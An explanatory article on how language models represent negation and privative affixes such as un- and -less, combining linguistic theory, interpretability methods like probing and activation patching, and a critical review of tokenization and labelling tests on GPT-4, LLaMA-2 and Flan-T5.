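# How language models represent negation and the absence of a property

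## Negation, absence and how researchers look inside language models

Speakers use negation to deny something or describe it as missing. English has a separate word for this, as in "She is not happy", and parts of words with a similar meaning, as in "She is unhappy" and "The situation is hopeless". Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely produce such words, although nobody has written a rule for "un-" or "-less" into them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out what a model computes when it reaches the word "hopeless". Understanding those experiments requires a few terms from linguistics and a rough picture of how the models work.

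### "Not happy", "unhappy" and "hopeless"

An affix is a piece that attaches to a word or stem to make a new word, such as un- at the front or -less at the end. The base is what the affix attaches to, so "happy" is the base of "unhappy" and "hope" is the base of "hopeless". Affixal negation uses an affix to express negation, instead of a separate word like "not".

If Chris feels neither good nor bad, "Chris is happy" is false and "Chris is not happy" is true, but "Chris is unhappy" is also false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) uses the same pair of words to illustrate a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. "Not happy" is the contradictory of "happy", so exactly one of them is true of Chris at any time. "Unhappy" is a contrary of "happy", so they cannot both be true at once, but they can both be false, as they are here.

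It follows that "unhappy" entails "not happy", but not the reverse. Nor does "not unhappy" entail "happy", since Chris on an ordinary day is neither happy nor unhappy. All contradictories of a sentence are true in exactly the same circumstances, but a sentence can have several contraries that differ from one another, a point the encyclopedia credits to the philosopher Peter Geach. For example, "Chris is unhappy" and "Chris is miserable" both exclude "Chris is happy", but differ in meaning. A request for "the opposite" of a word can therefore have more than one good answer.

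People who hear "She is not happy" often take it to mean that she is rather unhappy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this as an inference: the listener assumes that she is either happy or unhappy, and concludes that she is unhappy because the speaker has ruled out "happy". People don't usually take "not sad" to mean "happy" in the same way, an asymmetry that the entry attributes to politeness. These habits complicate any test of the distinction between "not happy" and "unhappy". Someone who treats the two as equivalent may have missed the logical difference or may be following ordinary usage, and the same is true of a language model that learned from ordinary usage.

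"Hopeless" is also privative: it describes something as lacking a thing or property, often one that people would expect it to have. Aristotle, whose account the encyclopedia quotes, tied this expectation to nature and to time. On his account, a creature is toothless only if it has no teeth at an age when it should have them. Neither a chair nor a newborn kitten is blind, because chairs do not see by nature and the kitten is too young to see. The same expectation helps explain why hardly anyone would call a stone unhappy, even though it is not happy. "Contradictory" and "contrary" describe how one statement bears on the truth of another, whereas "privative" describes what a word attributes to a thing, so it is not an alternative to the other two. How strong the lack is, and what is lacking, vary by affix and by word.

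Linguists also call adjectives such as "fake" privative, because they seem to exclude what they modify from the noun's category, so that a fake gun would not be a gun. These adjectives differ from privative affixes, which mark the absence of a thing or property.

### Meaning from parts

Much of the interest in words like "unhappy" comes from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. "Unhappy", for instance, combines un- and "happy" by putting the prefix in front. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the two usual reasons for accepting some version of the principle. People understand expressions they have never met before, and people who understand some complex expressions can usually understand others that recombine the same parts. A reader may,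 for example, understand "unclickable" on first seeing it. Opponents answer that these abilities have limits and may have other explanations. They also point to expressions whose meaning seems to change with the speaker's intentions or the setting, even though none of the parts changes meaning in that way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes standing meaning, which convention fixes, from occasion meaning, which a listener works out partly from context. "I conquered Gaul" has one standing meaning, but Caesar and Cicero would make different claims with it. What a speaker merely suggests is not part of compositional meaning. So when people hear "not happy" as "rather unhappy", this is not a counterexample to compositionality, because the words themselves only deny that someone is happy and the listener infers the rest.

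The principle also does not specify how a meaning is worked out. A person could store "unhappy" in memory as a whole word and never assemble it, and its meaning could still be exactly what "un-" and "happy" jointly determine. Showing that a language model handles a word in a way that fits the meanings of its parts therefore does not show that it does so by combining representations of those parts. That requires separate evidence and is harder to establish.

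### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all these models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Depending on the model, "unhappy" may be one token or several, and if it is split, the pieces may not be the prefix "un-" and the base "happy".

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. As the text passes through the model's layers, every layer adds something to the vector at each position, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because the layers only add, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

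final vector = starting vector + everything the attention layers added + everything the MLP layers added

This leaves out some rescaling between layers, but it is why researchers can ask how much a single component contributed to an output.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head's basic function as retrieving relevant information from the residual stream. At each position, the head computes a "query" and compares it with "keys" from that position and the earlier ones. Positions with better matches get more weight, and the head adds a weighted mixture of information from all these positions to the current vector. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers apply the same transformation to each position separately, turning the information there into something new. Barez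 and colleagues note that these layers often retrieve factual knowledge.

Only attention moves information between positions, and in these models it moves information only forwards. In "She is not happy", the vector at "not" can contain nothing about "happy", because "happy" comes later. The model can therefore combine the two only at "happy" or later, and an attention head has to bring the information about "not" there. Similarly, if the model receives "hopeless" as two tokens, "hope" and "less", it can combine them no earlier than "less". If "hopeless" is a single token, its starting vector already corresponds to the whole word, so no transfer within the word is necessary. Affixal negation may therefore pose a different computational problem from "not", and the problem may even differ from one word to the next.

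To predict the next token, the model converts the final vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers often look at the difference between two logits, which can show changes too small to alter the model's answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for which one can subtract the logit of "frog" from that of "mammal". A difference of 0 means the two continuations are equally probable, a difference of 1 means "mammal" is about 2.7 times as probable as "frog", and a difference of 2 means it is about 7.4 times as probable.

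### Ways of studying a model

The most direct method is the behavioural test, in which researchers give the model a prompt and examine its output. Such tests are quick and can cover thousands of words, but they do not reveal how the model produced its answer. A model that gives "unhappy" as an opposite of "happy" may have added the prefix "un-" to "happy", or it may have learned the two words as a pair. Wrong answers are also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, because a different prompt might have brought it out.

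A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. They might collect vectors from sentences with and without negation and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the groups, but that information may not be negation. A probe for words with the negative prefix "un-" could do well by detecting the letters "un", which also begin "uncle" and "under". A powerful enough classifier can also pick up accidental patterns, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report how much better the real one does.

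The logit lens needs no training. It converts a vector from a middle layer into logits as if it came from the final layer, which gives a list of the tokens the model would favour if processing stopped there. If tokens such as "sad" ranked high at the position of "unhappy", that would be a useful clue to what the vector represents. But middle layers may store information in a format that doesn't suit the final conversion, so a jumbled list is weak evidence that a meaning is missing. The lens also shows only single tokens, so an idea that takes several tokens to express will appear in fragments or not at all.

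Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and so are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few for any one input. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and total feature activity, and the second penalty keeps the active features few. Researchers then name a feature after the texts on which it is most active, but the name is an interpretation. A feature that is active on "hopeless", "useless" and "worthless" might track absence, the suffix or a gloomy tone, and only further examples ("painless", "harmless") could separate these readings. Failing to find a feature for a concept doesn't prove much either, because, as Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Mechanistic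 Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, the dictionary is not guaranteed to contain that concept. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims about neural networks, adds that the method presupposes that the directions it finds are the model's own features and not an arbitrary alternative.

Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders can show that researchers can decode some information from a vector, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that early researchers largely took for granted that models use the information probes can decode. Suppose a probe can tell from the vector at "happy" whether "not" came before it. That information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, in which case removing it would not change the model's next word. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers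 have to change the vector and see how the output changes.

Activation patching does this by copying a value from one run of the model into another. In the amphibian example, researchers could run the model on "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and save the vector at "amphibian" in one layer. They would then run the version with "not", replace the vector at "amphibian" with the saved one, and let the model finish. If the difference between the logits of "mammal" and "frog" moves towards its value in the sentence without "not", the two vectors differed in something that affects the answer. The result supports this conclusion only for that pair of prompts, location and measure, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses how much results depend on such choices. The copied vector might also activate a pathway that plays no part in normal processing. According to *Position*,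 users of the method usually assume that this doesn't happen.

Ablation instead disables a component. Cirillo and colleagues describe three common versions, in which researchers replace the component's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its value from a different input. The last is the exchange used in patching. Zhou and colleagues use a milder form for attention, in which a head can draw only on the current token and the first token in the text, while the rest of the computation stays in place.

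Ablation most directly tests whether a component is necessary. Barez and colleagues measure this as the share of performance that disappears, so a component whose removal cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 40% would score 0.5. To test whether a component is sufficient, researchers replace everything except that component. Both tests need comparisons. Removing a large part of a model may damage everything it does, so a drop in performance on negated sentences means little unless performance on other tasks holds up and removing random components of the same size does less harm. An unchanged score is also hard to interpret, because another part of the model may carry the same information.

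Researchers can also ablate exactly what a probe has found. In amnesic probing, they subtract the vector's component along the direction the probe relies on and check whether the model's answers get worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) refines the comparison with a sparse autoencoder. It ranks features by how closely they match the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's output, then intervenes on each group separately. Such erasure usually leaves traces of the property behind or removes something else along with it. For example, a direction for "negated" that overlapped with one for "unpleasant" would be difficult to remove alone.

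## What a negative affix says and what it leaves to context

Anyone looking for "absence" inside a language model first needs some idea of what words like "hopeless" and "unhappy" mean. The suffix -less means something like "without", and the un- in "unhappy" marks some kind of opposite. But a homeless person and a wireless keyboard lack things in quite different ways, and since the suffix is the same, the difference must come from something else.

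### A formal entry for -less

The suffix -less usually attaches to a noun N and yields an adjective. A first attempt at its meaning is:

x is N-less if there is no y such that y is N and x stands in relation R to y

In logical notation the condition is ¬∃y [N(y) ∧ R(x, y)], where ¬ means "it is not the case that", ∃y means "there is at least one y such that" and ∧ means "and". For "Chris is shoeless", x is Chris, N is "shoe" and R is "is wearing". The condition is met if Chris is wearing no shoes, even if there are shoes in Chris's wardrobe.

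The linguist Rochelle Lieber (2004), in *Extending the system*, a chapter of her book *Morphology and Lexical Semantics*, arrives at a similar meaning by another route. She builds the meanings of words and affixes from a small set of features, most of which can have a plus or minus value. Her entry for -less is:

[−dynamic, −Loc ([ ], base)]

The first feature makes the result a state rather than an event. "Loc" stands for location, and its minus value expresses absence. Lieber also gives the minus value to the prepositions "without" and "minus", and the plus value to "in" and "on". The empty brackets are a slot for the thing that lacks something, and the base fills the other slot, so "shoeless" describes the state of being without shoes.

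Other languages give some support to the idea that privative meaning combines negation with existence. Mackenzie (2025), in *Privatives and negation in Functional Discourse Grammar*, notes that all languages have negation but not all have a special form for "without". He cites Vinogradov's work on Indigenous languages of Mesoamerica and the south-western United States, many of which have no such form. Some of their speakers have borrowed the Spanish word *sin*. Others use a construction that translates literally as "John came, there was not Mary", which puts ¬∃ almost directly into words.

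Neither the logical entry nor Lieber's specifies what it takes for someone to "have" a shoe. The letter R is only a placeholder for that condition.

### Four words and four relations

For "homeless", R is roughly "lives in". It can't be "owns", because tenants who own no property are not homeless, and someone who owns a house may become homeless when a flood makes it uninhabitable.

For "childless", R is "is a parent of", so a teacher who spends every day with thirty children may still be childless. A woman whose only son is forty is not childless, because "child" here means a son or daughter of any age rather than a young person. The right relation therefore also depends on the sense of the base.

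To understand "careless", a reader has to supply a verb like "takes" or "exercises". A careless nurse takes too little care. A neglected patient also lacks care, but only in the sense of not receiving it, which doesn't make the patient careless.

"Wireless" is the least obvious of the four. R must be closer to "uses to send its signals" than to "contains", since most wireless keyboards have wires inside. For a wireless router, R must cover only the link between the router and the devices around it, because the router often receives its internet connection through a cable.

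The same flexibility appears outside English. *“Lacking” in Australian languages* (Ephraums, 2021) surveyed the reference grammars of 62 Australian languages and found markers of absence on nouns in 49 of them, though the sample was not balanced across language families. In Nyangumarta, adding the suffix *-majirri* to the word for "hair" gives "bald". Speakers can also add it to the words for "tree" and "creek" to describe country that has neither. In one dialect of Yandruwandha, the suffix *-pani* on "elder brother" describes a man who has no brothers. In these examples, the suffixes negate the relations of having a body part, containing a landscape feature and having a brother.

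Many Australian languages pair this marker with one that means "having", which is just as flexible. Ephraums reports Saulwick's earlier finding that the positive marker covers a person having hair, a place having trees, and a person possessing an item or having company. English "with" is similarly flexible. Mackenzie distinguishes companions ("with his wife"), instruments ("with the latest software"), manner ("with alacrity") and circumstances ("with their teacher helping them"), and shows that "without" can negate all four. The variation in R therefore seems to come from the idea of having and carry over to words for lacking.

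### Base, sentence and world knowledge

One kind of context is the base itself, from which readers can sometimes largely work out R. *The Lexical Semantic Framework for Morphology*, Andreou's overview of Lieber's approach, separates ordinary nouns from relational ones such as "leg", "friend" and "mother". A friend is always somebody's friend, so the noun's meaning includes a slot for that other person. "Child" in the sense of "son or daughter" is also relational. Once readers have settled on this sense, they need little else to interpret "childless".

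"Home" is less clear. Lieber's framework divides a word's meaning into a "skeleton", which matters to grammar and is shared by all speakers, and a "body", which includes cultural and factual knowledge. In Andreou's example, the body of "bed" includes the fact that beds are for sleeping. The body of "home" would presumably include the fact that people live there, which would supply R for "homeless". Whether that fact counts as part of the base's meaning or as world knowledge depends on the theory. Andreou adds that the factual part of the body varies between speakers. For example, some people know that pistons are parts of engines, while others know only that they have something to do with cars.

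In other cases, the meaning of a word with a negative affix depends on the noun it describes. A hopeless person feels no hope, whereas a hopeless situation offers none. Similarly, a careless driver takes too little care, but a careless remark is one that somebody made without enough care.

The position of the noun an adjective describes matters in a transformer because information moves only from earlier words to later ones. In "The situation is hopeless", the vector at "hopeless" can already reflect the situation. In "a hopeless situation", the noun comes after the adjective, so the model would have to compute the exact relation between them afterwards or infer it from earlier text.

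World knowledge matters most for "wireless". Someone who knows what wires are and what "-less" means, but has never seen a keyboard with a cable, could not tell which wires a wireless keyboard lacks. The noun "keyboard" and the grammar of the phrase would not help much.

### Expectation

The formal entry does not include expectation, so if N is "sight" and R is "has", a stone counts as sightless. Yet people don't call stones blind, and Aristotle, in *The Categories*, includes a natural expectation in his definition of privation.

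Aristotle's later list of the senses of privation, in the *Metaphysics*, is looser. It allows that a plant may be called "deprived" of eyes simply because eyes are something a thing might naturally have. He also distinguishes a mole, which lacks what animals in general have, from a blind man, who lacks what he himself would normally have. Stricter senses also depend on age, organ and circumstances, and a separate sense covers taking a thing away by force. Aristotle suggests that there are as many kinds of privation as there are words with negative prefixes.

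English words with -less vary in much the same way. "The stone is childless" sounds like a joke, but "Mercury is moonless" is a good sentence. It seems to be enough that other planets have moons, even if no astronomer expects Mercury to have one.

"The stone is childless" sounds odd, and so does "The stone is not childless." This suggests that the expectation of having children is a presupposition, which speakers take for granted whether they affirm the sentence or deny it. Adding the expectation to the entry as a condition, so that x is N-less only if x would normally have an N, would make the first sentence false and the second true, but it wouldn't explain why the second sounds odd. Alternatively, "The stone is childless" may be true but so pointless that people look for another reason for saying it. The entry would then need no change, and the oddness would come from ordinary reasoning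 about conversation.

Expectation also influences which words exist. Laurence Horn, in *The Singular Square*, argues that when un- attaches to a simple adjective, the adjective usually names the normal or expected state. English therefore has "unhappy" but not "unsad". People would call a failed comedy unfunny, but not a tragedy. Horn also cites a novel whose narrator calls artificial flowers "unalive", which works because we expect flowers to be alive.

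Horn (2002), in *Uncovering the un-word*, extends the idea to nouns such as "Un-Cola", a slogan for the soft drink 7-Up. He finds that an un-noun can describe either something just outside a category that serves the same purpose, as 7-Up does for cola, or a poor example within the category, such as an "unhotel", which is still a hotel. The prefix on these nouns therefore doesn't even determine whether the thing belongs to the category.

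In some languages, speakers can use a privative form to convey that they expected the opposite. Mackenzie gives a Skolt Saami sentence about an altar that did not burn. The speaker first says, literally, that it "remained without burning" and then repeats the point with ordinary negation. Following the linguist Miestamo, Mackenzie explains that the privative form signals an unusually strong expectation that the altar would burn.

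Tone can also differ. Lieber observes that "shoeless" and "shoe-free" express the same absence, but "shoeless" sounds rather negative and "shoe-free" sounds positive. Many people choose between "childless" and "child-free" on this basis.

### How strong the opposite is

"Unhappy" is a contrary of "happy", so a person can be neither. Horn illustrates a similar gap with a fair coin. "It is unlikely that the coin will land heads" is false because a probability of one half is not low, but "It is not likely that the coin will land heads" can be true because one half is not high either. People may also take "not likely" in the stronger sense of "unlikely", but "unlikely" has only that sense.

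A negative prefix can produce a contradictory rather than a contrary. A person who is not married is unmarried, with nothing in between. According to Lieber, the result depends on whether the base is gradable, meaning that it comes in degrees. People can be more or less happy or kind, so "unhappy" and "unkind" are contraries. "Married" and "finite" do not come in degrees, so "unmarried" and "infinite" are contradictories. On this account, un-, in- and dis- do not need separate meanings for the two kinds of opposite.

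Lieber lists about 75 adjectives with these prefixes, and every one fits the pattern. However, she judged both the gradability of each word and the kind of opposite herself, which weakens the evidence. She expects other speakers to classify some words differently but thinks their judgements will still fit the pattern. Some of her examples make that doubtful. For instance, she treats "inexact" as non-gradable and contradictory, but people describe one measurement as more exact than another. If every measurement is also either exact or inexact, the word has a gradable base and a contradictory meaning, which her rule excludes.

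The choice of prefix can also determine which sense of the base is relevant. "Professional" can mean that someone practises a profession, which is a yes-or-no matter, or that someone behaves as a professional should, which comes in degrees. A nonprofessional photographer takes pictures for pleasure, while an unprofessional one might arrive late at a wedding. Lieber argues that non- has the same basic meaning as the other prefixes but tends to combine with the neutral sense of the base, which is why it usually produces contradictories.

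Horn had described a scale of this kind in *A Natural History of Negation*. As Lieber quotes him, words with in- tend to express a judgement, words with non- tend to be descriptive, and words with un- lie in between. He also held that in- tends to attach only to bases that come in degrees. Lieber disputes this, citing words such as "infinite" and "inedible".

The prefix a- raises the same questions. Horn identifies it as the Greek marker of privation and gives "atypical" and "atheist" as examples. "Amoral" usually describes someone or something outside morality, while "immoral" describes a violation of it. People have long disputed the meaning of "atheist". Some use it for anyone who has no belief in a god, and others only for those who believe that there is none. The second meaning is stronger, and the prefix alone doesn't determine which is intended.

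The suffix -less also varies in strength. Its formal entry requires that there be none of the thing, yet someone who dozed for an hour may complain of a sleepless night, and a penniless student may have a few coins. Aristotle noted that people in his day used "kernel-less" for something with very little kernel, "footless" for an animal with imperfect feet and "uncuttable" for something merely hard to cut. The entry can accommodate such uses if context also determines what counts as an N, so that an hour of dozing doesn't count as sleep. Context must then supply both the relation R and a threshold for N.

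### States and reversals

"Unhappy" describes a state, while "untie" describes an action. Some linguists, including David Dowty, have concluded that English has two different "un-" prefixes that sound the same, one for adjectives and one for verbs. The two seem to have separate origins.

Lieber thinks one meaning is enough, so her entry for un-, in- and dis- contains only the feature for absence, and the base determines what is absent. To button a coat is roughly to cause it to become buttoned. If the negation applies to the final state, "unbutton" means "cause to become not buttoned", which amounts to reversing the action. Her account also explains why nobody says "unexplode", because the result of an explosion is permanent. Horn likewise observes that these verbs reverse the result of an action and not the action itself. For example, a person can untie a knot with scissors, without performing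 the original movements in reverse.

"Unlockable" has two readings on either view, because its parts can combine in two orders:

- un- + [lock + -able]: impossible to lock
- [un- + lock] + -able: possible to unlock

In "The shed was unlockable, so anyone could walk in", "unlockable" only makes sense as "impossible to lock". In "The phone is unlockable with a fingerprint", it only makes sense as "possible to unlock". Each reading is complete, and the sentence shows which one the speaker intends, whereas with "hopeless" the sentence helped to fill in a relation that the word left open.

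"Unpacked" is ambiguous in a similar way. An unpacked suitcase is empty, either because nobody has packed it yet or because somebody has just taken everything out.

### Look-alikes and meanings that people have to learn

Unlike the words above, "uncle" and "bless" only look as if they contain the negative affixes un- and -less. Readers rarely notice the resemblance, because "cle" and "b" are not words.

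"Inflammable" means "easily set on fire", although it looks like "flammable" with a negative prefix. It comes from the Latin verb *inflammare*, "to set on fire", where in- means something like "into". This in- is spelled the same as the negative in- in "inedible", so people have to know the word, and a language model that relied on spelling would get it wrong.

"Priceless" and "invaluable" contain negative affixes, but their meanings don't quite follow from their parts. Suppose that R in the entry for -less is "would sell for". A priceless painting is then one that would not sell at any price. This fits a great painting whose owner might refuse every offer, but it also fits a broken umbrella that nobody would buy, and the umbrella isn't priceless. The word has come to apply only at the top of the scale. Likewise, "invaluable" advice is advice whose value is too great to estimate, not advice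 whose value nobody has estimated. A speaker who knew "price", "value" and the affixes could not predict these meanings with confidence, especially as "worthless" applies at the bottom of the scale.

Some words in -less don't have the kind of base the entry requires. Lieber notes a small group in which -less attaches to a verb, such as "tireless". A tireless campaigner is one who doesn't tire. (In American spelling, "tireless" could also have the regular sense, "without tires".) The base of "ruthless" is "ruth", a noun meaning "pity" that few people now use. Ephraums similarly found idiomatic expressions with a privative marker in many of the Australian languages she surveyed.

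### How much a fixed meaning can explain

The suffix -less could still have one meaning rather than dozens, with a gap, R, that the situation fills. The word "she" works this way: it has one meaning but refers to different people on different occasions. This is an attractive account of "homeless", "careless" and "hopeless", and it also explains how people understand new words. Readers can understand "a lidless cup" or "a printerless office" the first time they see it because cups and offices have familiar relations to lids and printers.

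If R could be any relation, the account would explain very little, since a "childless" person could be one who has never met a child. Allowing only relations that people express with "have" or "with" rules out meeting, but still lets in too many relations. The restriction is natural because lacking and having match closely across languages. But a teacher can say that she has thirty children this year, and having no class this year would not make her childless.

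People seem to have settled on one relation for "childless" when it describes a person, and no longer work it out each time. The gap account therefore fits new words best. Familiar words may have started with the relation left open, then kept the one speakers used most. This also makes "childless" weaker evidence than "printerless" about how people or models combine meanings.

Extending the same account to un- and in- requires more than a new value for R. "Unhappy" contains no noun for something the person lacks, so its entry has to place the person on a scale and mark off a region at the unhappy end. Lieber uses a single feature of absence for both affixes and derives privation, both kinds of opposite and reversal from it. The feature is so general that it doesn't determine by itself where the unhappy region begins. A reader needs to know about happiness, and often about the person too,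 to work that out.

A gap in the meaning of an affix doesn't explain why "unlockable" has two structures or why "priceless" never applies to a worthless umbrella, and it is irrelevant to "uncle" and "inflammable", which contain no negative affix. Interpreting these words requires knowing which parts a word has, how they group together and what speakers conventionally use the whole word for. The gaps themselves may not be a problem for compositionality, since a fixed rule could still determine what context has to supply.

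## Tests of whether models recognise negative affixes

Testing whether a model recognises "hopeless" as negative is simpler than testing what it takes the word to mean. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) report the fullest set of such tests in *Revisiting subword tokenization*. They suspected that tokenizers, which cut text into tokens before a model processes it, might cause models to miss negation. Tokenizers cut words according to statistics, not meaning, so a cut can fall in the middle of an affix.

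The large models in these tests were GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5, which OpenAI, Meta and Google released in 2022 and 2023. The scores are therefore out of date, but the tests are still useful.

### The word list

Truong and colleagues used a list of 2,089 affixal negations, such as "unintended", and their 2,055 counterparts, such as "intended". The numbers differ because a word can have more than one opposite. For example, "intrusive" has both "unintrusive" and "extrusive". The list comes from *Building a Dictionary of Affixal Negations* by van Son, van Miltenburg and Morante (2016). They used an existing classification of affixal negations to annotate all the direct antonym pairs in WordNet, a large database of English words.

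This method starts from opposites and then looks for affixes, so it also picks up pairs that differ in direction or amount. The list's Hugging Face page, *affixal negation*, shows "overachievement" as a word without negation, presumably because it is paired with "underachievement". Whether "underachievement" is a negation in the same sense as "unhappy" is debatable, and many of GPT-4's apparent errors involve words of this kind.

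### Where tokenizers cut words

Truong and colleagues sorted each tokenizer's output into three classes, according to what happened to the affix. With their example "anticlimatic" (usually spelled "anticlimactic"), the classes are:

- anti + clima + tic: correct, because the prefix "anti" is a token
- anticlima + tic: under-segmented, because the prefix is inside a longer token
- ant + i + clima + tic: over-segmented, because a cut goes through the prefix

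This score depends only on the affix, so the first split counts as correct even though it breaks the base into two pieces that mean nothing here.

T5's tokenizer did best, but it preserved the affix in only about 75% of the negative words. GPT-4's preserved it in 67%, LLaMA-2's in 66% and BERT's in 52%. Most failures were under-segmentation. For instance, tokenizers often produced "ill" instead of "il" in "illogical", and "at" instead of "a" in "atypically".

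A common word that a tokenizer leaves whole also counts as under-segmented. If "unhappy" is a single token, it fails the test because "un" is only part of that token, but the model then doesn't need to find the prefix. The score puts such words in the same class as "anticlinal", a term from geology, even though GPT-4's tokenizer cuts that word into "antic", "l" and "inal", which seems much more likely to cause trouble.

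### Labelling words as negative

Truong and colleagues then asked the models whether each word on the list contains negation. One version of the prompt contained only the question. Another also explained what negation meant and gave two examples: "decentralize", which contains negation, and "deserve", which only happens to start with "de". The table gives the percentage of words each model labelled correctly.

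| Model | Negative words, question only | Negative words, with examples | Other words, question only | Other words, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.3 | 89.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 93.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 97.6 | 99.3 |

GPT-4's score on the negative words rose by almost 11 points when it was given an explanation and two examples. Some of its earlier errors must therefore have come from the question rather than from ignorance of the words. "Does this word contain negation?" is an unusual question, and people might also need to ask what counts as negation.

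Truong and colleagues also trained five smaller models on 80% of the list and tested them on the rest, where they scored between 93% and 95%. These scores are less impressive than they seem because many words in the non-negative half of the list, such as "harmonious" and "treated", don't look negative. A model could therefore do fairly well just by learning how negative affixes are spelled.

Tokenization mattered less than expected. Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between preserving the affix and labelling the negative words correctly. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 preserved almost the same share of affixes, but when given examples, GPT-4 labelled 89% of the negative words correctly and LLaMA-2 only 77%. Correct splits were still more common among the words that models labelled correctly. The correlation might have been stronger if the score had separated words left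 whole from words cut in the wrong place.

When Truong and colleagues broke the labels down by affix, they found roughly as many right answers as wrong ones overall, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The result would make sense if each affix counted equally, however many words it appeared in. The models would then have done well on a few common affixes and badly on many rare ones.

### GPT-4's 235 errors

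With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 made 235 errors, nearly all of them negative words that it labelled as not negative. Truong and colleagues sorted them by type:

| Type of error | Examples | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of action | divest, diverge, detach | 21.3% |
| Reversal of direction | outdoors, descending, downstairs | 20.4% |
| Ordinary affixal negation | illicit, immortal, informality | 17.0% |
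| Insufficiency | hypoglycemia, inferior, underpay | 13.2% |
| Mistakes in the list | uncle, intense, increment | 10.6% |
| Positive sentiment | fearless, indispensable, unselfishly | 8.1% |
| Wrongness | infamy, malignant, misconstruction | 4.7% |
| Rare words | asyndetic, abactinal, syncategorem | 4.7% |

GPT-4 was right to reject "uncle", which probably got onto the list as the opposite of "aunt".

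"Downstairs" shouldn't count as a negation of "upstairs" either. Nobody can be both at once, but nobody can be both six and seven years old, and "seven" isn't a negation of "six". "Downstairs" also isn't built on "upstairs". Both words add a direction to "stairs", and there is no more reason to call one negative than the other.

"Inferior" doesn't contain a negative affix. It comes from a Latin word for "lower", and there is no base "ferior". It has a slightly better claim to count as negative, since an inferior product is not as good as another, but any comparison implies a negation of this kind. "Shorter", for example, implies "not as tall" without containing a negative affix. "Underpay" is a harder case. Someone who underpays a worker doesn't pay enough, so the word entails a negation, although it directly describes a low amount.

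GPT-4's errors on verbs that reverse an action are more serious, because the prompt had used "decentralize" as an example of negation. "Detach" also fits Lieber's account of "unbutton", since a detached trailer is no longer attached. GPT-4 may have missed these verbs because, unlike "decentralize", they don't contain a recognisable base. Removing the prefix from "detach" leaves "tach", and removing it from "diverge" and "divest" leaves "verge" and "vest", which are English words with unrelated meanings.

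Words of direction and mistakes in the list together make up 31% of the errors, and GPT-4's answer was reasonable in most of those cases. The ordinary negations among the errors, such as "immortal", number about 40, or 2% of the negative half of the list. The 89% score therefore probably understates how well GPT-4 did. The score can't be corrected, though, because Truong and colleagues sorted only the errors, and GPT-4 may also have received credit for calling other words of direction negative.

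For words like "fearless", Truong and colleagues suggest that models confuse negation with negative sentiment, probably because they have seen so much sentiment-analysis data. This is plausible, but the group contains only about 19 words, and supporting the explanation would require knowing how many other positive words on the list GPT-4 labelled correctly. If it missed 19 out of 30 positive words, they were clearly a problem, but 19 out of 300 would be a lower error rate than its average.

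### Hyphens, invented words and look-alikes

To test whether tokenizers were causing errors by splitting words in the wrong places, Truong and colleagues added a hyphen after each negative prefix, turning "unintended" into "un-intended", and similarly separated the suffixes. The tokenizers then preserved 93% to 98% of the affixes. Accuracy on the negative words rose from 77% to 96% for LLaMA-2, from 86% to 95% for Flan-T5 and from 89% to 92% for GPT-4.

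A hyphen changes the tokens, but it also shows that "un" is a separate part of the word, which is most of what the task requires the model to recognise. A person unsure about "abactinal" would find "ab-actinal" easier for the same reason. Better tokenization and this extra hint could each explain the improvement, so it does not necessarily conflict with the missing correlation. A fairer test would include misleading hyphens, as in "de-serve", but the published results for hyphenated real words cover only the negative ones.

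The next test used invented words, which a model can't have memorised. Truong and colleagues combined each of 11 words, including "roagly" and "vibble", with 40 negative affixes and 40 other affixes, giving 880 items such as "dis-roagly" and "auto-roagly". One of the 11, "sprat", is a real word for a small fish. GPT-4 recognised only 43% of the items with negative affixes as negative, compared with 58% for LLaMA-2 and 63% for Flan-T5. The three models were right on 96% to 100% of the other items, so a hyphen alone didn't make them call an item negative.

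The low scores are weak evidence that models rely on memory and can't apply negative affixes to new words, because most of the errors involved affixes whose meaning depends on the base, such as a-, di-, ef-, para- and re-. If "drok" were a verb, "re-drok" would most naturally mean "drok again". It counts as negative in the answer key only because re- appears on a list of negative affixes. Not labelling it negative is at least as sensible, and GPT-4 may have scored lowest because it applied the label most cautiously. Results for un-, non- and -less alone would be much more informative, but Truong and colleagues give only the totals for all 40 affixes.

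They also tested the reverse mistake, calling a word negative just because it contains the letters of a negative affix. They collected 330 words without a negative meaning whose first or last token matches a negative affix. The list depends on the tokenizer, so they ran this test only on Flan-T5, which got 95.8% right. Most of its roughly 14 errors were on words like "unidirectional", which the tokenizer had split after "un" instead of "uni".

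This is good evidence that Flan-T5 wasn't simply reacting to a token such as "un", but it doesn't show that the model analysed the structure of each word. "Deserve" is common enough that a model could have learned its meaning without determining whether "de" is a prefix.

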